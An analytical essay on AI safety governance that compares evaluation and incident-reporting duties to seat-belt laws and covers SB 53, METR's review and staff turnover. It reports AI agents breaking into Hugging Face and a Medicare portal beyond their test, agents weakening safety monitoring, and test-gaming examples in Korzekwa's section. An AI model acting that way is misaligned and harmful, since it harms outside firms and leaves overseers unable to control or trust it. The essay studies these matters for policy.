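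Since January 2026, SB 53 has required a report before or with each release, so a card as late as Gemini's or Grok's would probably break the law if its developer were covered. The company might reply that an experimental release doesn't count, because the law exempts models that a developer shares mainly for development or evaluation. SB 53 also accepts a system card as the required report, so companies that already published one had little to change. This helps compliance but makes the law's effect hard to see. If Anthropic publishes a long system card in 2026, as it did in 2025, outsiders can't tell whether it would have done so without the law. They can learn more by watching the companies that published late or not at all, just as the effect of Britain's 1983 law could be seen only in drivers who weren't already wearing belts in 1982.

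Publication at release also leaves out models that a company uses only internally. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the first users of their most capable models, often with fewer safeguards than the public versions (*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026). SB 53 requires summaries of internal risks, but these go to a state office in confidence, and the public has no right to see them. Other companies can't see them either, so this part of the law can do little to create a norm among companies.

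### What METR found when it looked closer

A company can publish a safety report on time and still provide little evidence for its claims. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developer did not intend. The non-profit evaluator METR published a review of that claim, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 20 October.

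METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm and less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. If METR is right, the company's reassurance will no longer hold as its models improve, even if its staff keep carrying out the same checks on time.

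METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who read only the public report would have been too optimistic. Ontario's health ministry was in a similar position when hospitals reported using the surgical checklist in 98% of operations. But Anthropic let an outsider look and publish its criticism, which is more than most companies have done.

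Outside evaluators gained better access that autumn. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff would have access much like that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. In mid-November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

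The agreed scope of an investigation matters a great deal. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate. Mission Local reports that the company limited them to examining 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular behaviour in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the problem, so they could explain in detail what the agents had done but not why the company had failed to stop them.

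Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners is generous in one respect, because a bank can't send its examiners home. They work for a regulator with legal powers, whereas Anthropic invited METR's staff and OpenAI invited its assessors. The Illinois audits will be the first that an American AI company can't decline, and they don't begin until 2028. But METR now works inside both companies, so if it finds a good practice at one, it can expect the same of the other, much as INPO's inspectors did when they moved between nuclear plants.

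### Which incidents become public, and when

The California, New York and Illinois laws all require developers to report "critical safety incidents", which they define identically. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

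Arnold and Llerena apply the fourth definition to the Hugging Face break-in. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may simply have used every available way to finish the task. The test was meant to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the test setting probably doesn't exclude the incident. But it is hard to show that an attack with limited financial harm and no injuries materially increased the risk of catastrophe. They conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it. A California official was more definite at the August hearing, saying that the attack "did not meet the threshold".

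Under this definition, a company has to report an incident only once it has decided that the model was deceptive and that the risk had increased, but officials need details to judge either point themselves. Even then, SB 53 requires little more than the date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies. The state replied to critics that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is reasonable, but it is harder to justify a reporting duty that missed an attack by hundreds of agents on another firm.

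The public therefore learned of the break-in through voluntary statements. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI identified them as its own five days later. According to the California complaint, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. Five days is quick, but the incident check had already failed at its first task of detecting the incident.

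Other incidents took longer to come out. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* that the Australian government was not told until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable". The gap was at least 63 days, counting from 30 June to 1 September, compared with limits of 15 days for a reportable incident in California and three in New York. Those limits run from the day the company discovers an incident, so the delay might mean that OpenAI kept quiet or that it didn't know. Either would be a failure of incident checking, but the first would call for a stricter duty to report and the second for better monitoring.

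Mission Local cites a Reuters report of another case, in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website in May. The report linked the hijacking to OpenAI, which had not disclosed it.

By 16 October, OpenAI had publicly described 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, as Fortune reported that month in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. On 20 October, the company described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and it admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. No American law clearly required these disclosures.

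But the list is probably far from complete. The California complaint states that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the two counts measure the same thing, the company had published fewer than a quarter of the cases. But "losing control" may include episodes too trivial to interest outsiders. Without a shared definition, we can't tell from either number whether OpenAI is unusually careless or unusually frank.

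The timing is more informative because it suggests that companies were searching their records after a scandal, not reporting incidents routinely. Most of the 19 cases dated from May or June, before the attack on Hugging Face became public, but OpenAI published them afterwards. Other companies disclosed incidents in the same period. Mascellino counts four cases in which Anthropic's models entered outside systems without permission, and Meta reported an incident of its own in August. A routine would produce reports at a fairly steady rate, a few weeks after each event. The search was worth doing and may be how a routine starts, but it shows what companies do while regulators and reporters are watching.

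Companies also have a reason to stop reporting. Arnold and Llerena point out that while reporting is mostly voluntary, a company that comes forward attracts more scrutiny than one that stays silent. OpenAI's admission of 80 cases is now evidence against it in court, and a rival's lawyer could cite that as a reason not to report. A broader legal duty would remove some of this disadvantage, because every company would have to report. That may be why OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). But the state was investigating OpenAI at the time, so a wish to look cooperative would explain the request just as well.

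### An earlier requirement at a research conference

AI researchers have faced a compulsory safety routine before. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering possible harms as well as benefits. Authors received little guidance, and many had never written such a statement.

*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) analysed a sample of the statements and found that they differed widely in how specific they were and how far they admitted uncertainty. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2022) collected the statements from every accepted paper and concluded that, under later rules, authors would need better incentives to take the task seriously, clearer instructions and more open discussion of what they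 wrote. In May and Finch's terms, the conference had got authors to carry out the task without understanding it.

NeurIPS dropped the statement after a year and replaced it with a checklist. Under the 2025 rules, authors answered "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to questions about topics such as reproducibility, safeguards and societal impact, and gave a short justification. If a paper lacked the checklist, the conference rejected it without review. This makes authors almost certain to complete the checklist, but the quality of the answers depends on the authors and reviewers.

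The episode is a limited test of the seat-belt argument. One year is too short for a habit to form when most authors submit only once a year, and the new checklist still raised the subject, so we can't tell what authors would have done with no rule at all. But it shows how little a universal duty can achieve when nobody has settled what a good answer looks like. SB 53 has a similar weakness, since each company writes its own standard.

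### How a few companies' habits can set the legal bar

Custom can also become binding without any new law. Under negligence law, a person who is harmed can win damages from someone who failed to take reasonable care. Kierans and colleagues explain that American courts often look to customs and standards to decide what reasonable care is. If one developer doesn't test its models for hacking ability before release and every other leading developer does, a victim's lawyer can present the omission as evidence of negligence. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards, such as the risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST, may carry legal weight in the same way.

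Following custom is not a complete defence, however. In 1932 a court held the owner of a tugboat liable for lost cargo because the boat had no working radio receiver, which would have brought in storm warnings. Most tugboats had none either. The court compared the small cost of a receiver with the value of the cargo, and decided that the whole trade had been careless. The judge, Learned Hand, later put the comparison as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

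B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $5 billion of damage, and an evaluation would prevent half of that risk. The evaluation is then worth $2.5 million in avoided losses. If it costs $2 million, skipping it is negligent, even if no other company runs it.

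Nobody knows P for a new AI model to within a factor of ten, so a judge or jury may rely heavily on what other companies do. There are so few companies that the practices of three could set the custom for the industry. This could spread good practice quickly, as Arbel hopes. It could also make a company hesitate to adopt an expensive new test, because dropping it later would look bad in court, and its rivals could end up hoping that it doesn't adopt the test. A low shared standard would protect all of them, at least until a court held them liable anyway, as happened to the tugboat owners.

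No court seems to have decided yet how frontier models are customarily evaluated. The pending cases are mostly about chatbots and their users. National Law Review describes one where a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss all the claims, which included negligence, against the maker of a chatbot that a teenager had used before his suicide. PPC Land (2026) reports that Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 for negligence, among other things. If such a case goes to trial, other companies' published system cards would be an obvious place for lawyers to look for the standard of care.

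### Norm, scrutiny or neither

The practices differ too much for a single verdict.

| Practice | What it rests on in December 2026 | Best reading of the record |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety tests with a major release | Law in California; custom at three companies before that | A norm among the leading companies, and a weak one elsewhere |
| Following a published safety framework | Law in California; a promise before that | Unknown, because few outsiders can check |
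| Disclosing incidents that injured nobody | Mostly the company's own choice | Disclosure under scrutiny |
| Giving evaluators access like that of staff | Promises by Anthropic and OpenAI | Too new to judge |
| Hiring an outside auditor | The Accord; law in Illinois from 2028 | Neither yet |

There is fairly good evidence that publishing tests is a norm. Companies did it before the law and kept it up for years without a penalty for not doing so, and people at rival firms objected when one company broke the norm. But the norm covers whether companies publish tests, not how good the tests are, and METR's review shows how much the two can differ. Companies also departed from the norm in 2025 when a release was urgent or they could call the model experimental, which is when competition is strongest.

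The seat-belt argument hasn't really been tested for incidents, because the state laws don't cover most of what happened in 2026. Companies disclosed their cases after an embarrassing attack, while a state attorney general was investigating and Congress was asking questions. Disclosure will look more like a norm if companies still report small incidents within weeks of their happening once the California case is over. Official figures will be of limited help. From January 2027, California's emergency office must publish a yearly report on the critical incidents it has reviewed, but the figures will be anonymous and combined, so readers won't be able to tell which companies report everything and which report nothing.

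## How AI developers differ from drivers: numbers, turnover and incentives

Drivers number in the tens of millions, are mostly the same people from one year to the next, and benefit personally from wearing a belt. AI developers are few, their teams hire quickly, and their safety work mainly benefits other people. These differences weaken the seat-belt comparison, except for fast hiring, which can help a new practice as easily as it harms an old one.

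### A field of about six companies

The White House Accord has six signatories, a reasonable count of the American frontier developers, although Nvidia mainly makes chips. The best recent staffing data, reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), cover 10 companies. Zeki Data, a British company, tracked 20,900 research and advanced-engineering staff at these companies. It relied on public information, so it may have missed people, and it left out managers and executives. Even if the true number is twice as high, British drivers in 1983 outnumbered these staff by nearly 500 to one.

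If one of six companies stops testing properly, each of the other five sees compliance among its rivals fall from 100% to 80%. For the same fall among British drivers, four million people would have had to stop wearing seat belts at once. One chief executive's decision can therefore change the industry-wide expectations that a norm depends on.

A powerful customer can take advantage of this, because an official who wants a supplier without a particular safeguard has to persuade only one company of six. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept an arrangement on military AI that Anthropic had rejected. The letter's signatories accused American officials of trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", and argued that the tactic works only while nobody knows where the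 others stand.

Small numbers also make agreement easier. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours of each other on 12 September 2026. Nobody could get a fifth of all drivers to make an announcement on the same day. However, ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes putting the slowdown into practice as harder than endorsing it.

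A regulator gains even more from dealing with so few companies. If each of the six makes four major releases a year, the regulator has 24 evaluation reports to read, or about one a fortnight. But punishing a company would be harder, because a government that relies on it for defence or research may hesitate to stop its work, whereas no individual driver is that important.

### How quickly the staff change

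AI companies keep their staff fairly well. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, used LinkedIn profiles to estimate what share of employees were still at a company two years after joining. OpenAI kept the smallest share of the three specialist AI companies, at 67%, which means about 18% leave each year. Meta as a whole kept 64%.

Growth brings in many more newcomers than departures do. The table combines SignalFire's retention figures with Zeki's figures on growth and hiring.

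| | Staff still there after two years | Yearly growth in technical staff | People hired for each one who leaves | Newcomers as a share of technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 152% | 22 | 63% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 97% | 5.7 | 60% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 27% | about 2 | 43% |

The last column follows from the two before it. If OpenAI starts a year with 100 technical staff and grows by 97%, it ends with 197. At 5.7 hires per leaver, it must have hired about 118 people and lost about 21, so about 118 of the 197 are newcomers. This estimate is rough because the growth rates are averages over several years, the hiring ratios come from 2025 (summer 2026 for DeepMind), and some people leave in the year they arrive. But a loss of 21 people in 100 is close to SignalFire's figure for OpenAI, which is reassuring.

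OODA Loop cites much lower hiring ratios from SignalFire: 2.68 engineers hired for each one lost at Anthropic and 2.18 at OpenAI. If Anthropic had grown by 152% at that ratio, it would have lost staff equal to 90% of its starting headcount in a single year, which can't be true if 80% of recruits stay for two years. Using only SignalFire's retention and hiring figures, newcomers would make up about 24% of staff at Anthropic and 33% at OpenAI. So newcomers make up somewhere between a quarter and two-thirds of staff at these companies. By comparison, if people drive for 50 years on average, only about 2% of drivers are new in any year.

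If Zeki's growth rate for Anthropic is right, the company's technical staff has grown 16-fold in three years. At most about 6% of the current technical staff would have been there when the company wrote the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and the rest would have learned the reasons for it second-hand, if at all.

Company-wide figures also don't show moves between teams. Nolan cites a newspaper report that within about a year DeepMind had reassigned most of the people who wrote its best-known paper, on the protein-folding system AlphaFold2. Thirteen of the paper's 29 named authors have also left the company. If a team that runs safety evaluations broke up in the same way, the company's retention rate would barely change.

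But a newcomer to a company is not always new to the work. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year before August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, so most joined a direct rival and could bring good habits with them. However, SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, so if Anthropic has the better safety routines, few people are taking them to OpenAI.

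### What newcomers do to a practice

A short formula shows how turnover affects a practice:

s′ = (1 − r)s + ra

Here s is the share of staff who follow the practice this year, and s′ is the share next year. Turnover, r, is the share of staff who are newcomers, and a is the share of newcomers whom the company successfully trains in the practice. The formula assumes that people who stay don't change their behaviour and that people who leave are as careful as those who stay. Nobody has measured s or a at an AI company, so the inputs below are illustrative.

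| Staff following the practice at the start | Newcomers trained into it | After five years with 5% turnover | After five years with 40% turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 83% | 62% |
| 40% | 95% | 52% | 91% |

Turnover moves the share towards a, whatever its starting value. After five years at 40% turnover, only 8% of the original gap between s and a remains, compared with 77% at 5% turnover. A fast-growing company therefore loses an inherited norm quickly if it trains newcomers badly, but it can establish a new practice just as quickly if it trains them well.

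With 2% annual turnover, Britain would have needed about 89 years to raise belt wearing from 40% to 90% through new drivers alone, even if every one of them wore a belt. The 1983 law worked because people who were already driving changed their behaviour. A company with 60% annual turnover that trained 95% of its newcomers to run safety checks could achieve the same increase in three years without persuading any long-serving employee.

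The formula overestimates how well a practice survives at a company that gives no training and leaves newcomers to copy their colleagues, because a then depends on s. Suppose newcomers are 80% as likely to follow the practice as the people they join, so that a = 0.8s. A practice that starts at 90% falls to 59% after five years with 40% turnover, compared with 86% with 5% turnover. The decline continues because each group of newcomers learns from a slightly worse example. The replacement experiments with the point of light showed a similar decline.

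The assumption about leavers may also be wrong. If the people who care most about safety are the most likely to resign, the practice weakens faster than the formula predicts. In Granovetter's model, a few such departures could undo it.

### Different acts with different beneficiaries

| | Wearing a belt | Running a safety evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| What people do | The same movement on every trip | Tests that have to change with each model |
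| Who can see it | Anyone looking through the windscreen | Mostly the company's own staff |
| How to tell whether they did it properly | A glance is usually enough | Experts may disagree even after reading the results |
| What it costs | A couple of seconds | Computing power, experts' time and sometimes a delayed release |
| Who benefits | Mainly the wearer | Mostly people outside the company |
| What happens if others don't comply | The belt protects just as well | A rival may release its model first |
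| Who decides | The wearer | Executives, using results from staff |

Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, argued against treating AI like a product that a company builds, tests and then either releases or sends back for more work. One of his two reasons is that nobody can yet reliably tell from tests how a finished model will behave in use. In one of his examples, researchers trained a simulated robot to grasp an object, but it learned to put its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it. In another, simulated creatures evolved to recognise the test environment and stopped reproducing there, which hid the trait the researcher was trying to remove.

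His other reason is that an advanced model can do harm before it is released. This has since happened. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, when a duty that applied only at release would not yet have covered them.

The point about reliability is true but easy to overstate, because a test can miss some dangers and still catch others, as OpenAI's hacking tests did when they delayed Astra. Korzekwa himself accepts that product-style rules may be useful alongside other measures, especially early on. But the 1983 law required people to use a device that prevents about 60% of injuries in the front seats. Nobody has a comparable figure for evaluations, so even perfect compliance would improve safety by an unknown amount.

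Korzekwa also notes that the harm from an AI disaster would fall almost entirely on outsiders. A court following Learned Hand's formula would expect a company to run the evaluation that costs $2 million and prevents $2.5 million of expected damage. But if the company expects to pay for only a fifth of any damage, the evaluation saves it $500,000, for a net loss of $1.5 million. A two-week delay that costs $20 million in sales makes the loss far bigger. Part of that $20 million is business that only moves between companies, so the delay costs the public less than it costs the company. A driver faces no such conflict, because the belt protects the person who spends two seconds putting it on.

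### What staff report about the race

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research on training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his view that OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized" what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were locked in a race because they believed that no rival would be as responsible. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he accused both companies of caring more about beating their competitors than about safety.

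Two senior researchers who still worked at Anthropic agreed with much of what Coxon wrote. Their agreement matters because people who resign in protest are seldom typical of the staff they leave. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks wrote that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Neither had an obvious reason to embarrass Anthropic, which was preparing to go public at a valuation of perhaps $2 trillion. However, their statements are about the AI race as a whole, so they are only weak evidence about whether staff skip or rush particular tests.

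British campaigners spent the 1970s trying to persuade drivers that belts were worth wearing, but AI researchers hardly need persuading that their work is dangerous. In July 2026 staff at rival companies, including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to help build the means to slow AI development if necessary. It had more than 1,200 signatories in its first days (Nolan, 2026) and later passed 1,300. If they all belonged to the technical staff that Zeki counted, they were about 6% of it. That is well short of the 25% that was enough to shift Centola's online groups, though many people who agree with a petition never sign it.

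The signatories wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a classic prisoner's dilemma. A prisoner's dilemma is McAdams's problem of cooperation, in which each company does better by racing whatever the others do. But the signatories may be describing the milder problem of coordination, in which each company would slow down if it could be sure the others would too.

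Suppose that slowing down is worth 3 to a company if all its rivals slow down too, and 0 if any of them races. Racing is worth 2 if all the rivals slow down and 1 if they don't. If P is the chance that all the rivals slow down, slowing is worth 3P on average and racing is worth 2P + (1 − P), or 1 + P, so slowing is better when P is above one half. With five rivals who decide independently, each must be at least 87% likely to slow down, because 0.87⁵ is about 0.5. With 20 rivals, the figure would be 97%. Having few rivals therefore helps, but each company must still be very confident that the others will slow down. A law with credible inspections could provide that confidence, but American law can't provide it for Chinese companies, which Axios names as a main reason why American ones fear slowing down.

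Recent behaviour fits the milder problem somewhat better. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic put off training its next model until at least January 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no security incident had prompted the delay. He also announced an experimental 14-day wait before the company uses any model that "advances the frontier" in research on improving later ones. A company in a strict prisoner's dilemma would do neither. But a delay of a few weeks sets a company back far less than a lasting slowdown would, and it may please regulators and future shareholders.

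### Habits that lose their cue

The best recent evidence on what individual developers do comes from a related field, software security. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026), 15 professional software engineers described in interviews how they kept their code secure. They then worked on security-relevant programming tasks with an AI assistant, thinking aloud while the researchers watched. None asked for secure code in their first instruction to the assistant, although some had just explained the weakness that the task involved.

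The engineers still thought about security, but they now did so when reviewing the assistant's code rather than when writing code themselves. During review, security competed with deadlines, and the engineers considered it less consistently. They also trusted the assistant about as much with security-critical code as with routine code.

Wood and Neal's account of habit explains this well. An engineer who has written database queries for years may check each one for a familiar weakness as she types it. If the assistant types the query instead, she loses the cue and stops checking, even though her job, employer and knowledge haven't changed.

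The engineers' experience did not reliably predict how secure their code was. Some had learned their trade before AI assistants existed, some had adopted them in mid-career and some had always used them. A company can't assume that its long-serving staff will keep up old safety habits when the tools change.

The study is small, and the engineers were recommended by acquaintances or picked for variety. Even in a random sample, finding that none of 15 engineers asked for secure code at the start would be compatible with up to 18% of all engineers doing so. The engineers were also not evaluating frontier models. Some had invented their own routines, such as restricting what the assistant could do or asking it at the end whether any security problems remained. These worked when the engineers used them, but no employer or tool reminded them to. In May and Finch's terms, the engineers understood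 the practice but nobody had organised it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Whether staff are candid about safety depends on what they think happens to people who are. Around 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the evaluator to which OpenAI had given access. OpenAI and the dismissed staff agree on little beyond these facts.

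OpenAI says all three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said that each had done so more than once and that the problem went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," and strongly endorsed the three researchers' recommendations, which included continued work with outside evaluators. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it can't do its work without a high degree of trust. OpenAI did not publish the details.

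The researchers give a different account. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, according to Korbak, OpenAI told him only verbally that the reason was the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said he was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any company secrets. Wang said that OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She had been given access to the inbox for recruiting work, and said she had asked the IT department to remove her access once she no longer needed it, but the department had not done so.

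Outsiders can't tell who is right. The researchers can speak freely about their own cases but have an interest in clearing their names. OpenAI may have legal reasons not to discuss former staff, but it also has a reason to hide a bad decision if it made one. The three feared that the company would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. That has not happened, since OpenAI signed agreements in November with evaluators including METR.

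The dismissals may make the remaining staff more guarded with evaluators, even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three, because an engineer who believes she could lose her job over one conversation will be more careful in the next. The three dismissed employees wrote that colleagues were now afraid to speak. An anonymous staff survey could show how common this fear is, but neither side has produced one. Written rules on what staff may tell evaluators would help whoever is right, because staff could then be open without having to guess the limit.

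Drivers don't face anything like this. Nobody loses a job for wearing a belt, and few people's careers depend on someone who would rather they didn't wear one. Safety staff also depend on their employer for resources. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) describes a pattern at technology companies in which executives favour a safety team at first, then lose interest as commercial incentives take over and gradually withdraw its funding. A legal duty to run evaluations would make it harder to abolish such a team, but a company could still underfund it.

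### Licences, training and gates

If staff move too often for a company to preserve its norms, the profession could maintain them instead. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Sharma (2025) proposes that only licensed engineers should be allowed to build commercial AI products. They would have to complete standard training, prove their competence and follow technical and ethical guidelines, and they could lose their livelihood if they fell below a minimum standard of care. An engineer who moved from Anthropic to OpenAI would have the same duties at both companies. She would also be in a stronger position to refuse an improper order, because any licensed replacement would have to refuse it too.

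Licensing engineers suits a field where so many people leave for direct rivals. Its main weakness is that a licence's value depends on the standard behind it, and evaluators have not agreed on what a good evaluation of a frontier model looks like. An examination written in 2023 would have tested methods that are now out of date. Licensing also assumes that people do the engineering, since a professional body cannot strike off an AI model. Axios reports that Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the company's code by June 2026.

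Induction training is cheaper, and a company can start it without a law. In the formula it raises a, the share of newcomers who take up the practice, and it works fastest at the companies that hire fastest. A law could require it and let inspectors ask recent recruits what they had learned. But people can know what to do and still not do it, as Bappy's engineers showed within a single hour, so a company that counted everyone who passed the course would greatly overestimate a. Bappy and colleagues also cite research that found most of the material available to AI practitioners for learning about responsible AI consists of technical instruction and checklists. Newcomers could learn from it how to fill in a form without learning to recognise a worrying result.

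An automated gate runs the tests regardless of staff turnover. It can also restore a cue that developers have lost. Bappy and colleagues cite an experiment in which security prompts and guidelines reduced developers' use of insecure code from an AI assistant, so a well-timed reminder can work even on people who would otherwise forget.

The main weakness of a gate is that people stop thinking about whatever it handles for them. Bappy and colleagues describe an earlier study in which users lost their sense of control and awareness as security processes became less visible. Engineers who have never had to decide whether a model needs testing may not notice when the gate is broken or running the wrong test. At OpenAI, agents had already treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and agents could interfere with a software gate in the same way. Somebody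 outside the team waiting for the release would have to check the gate regularly, and would have to remember to do so.
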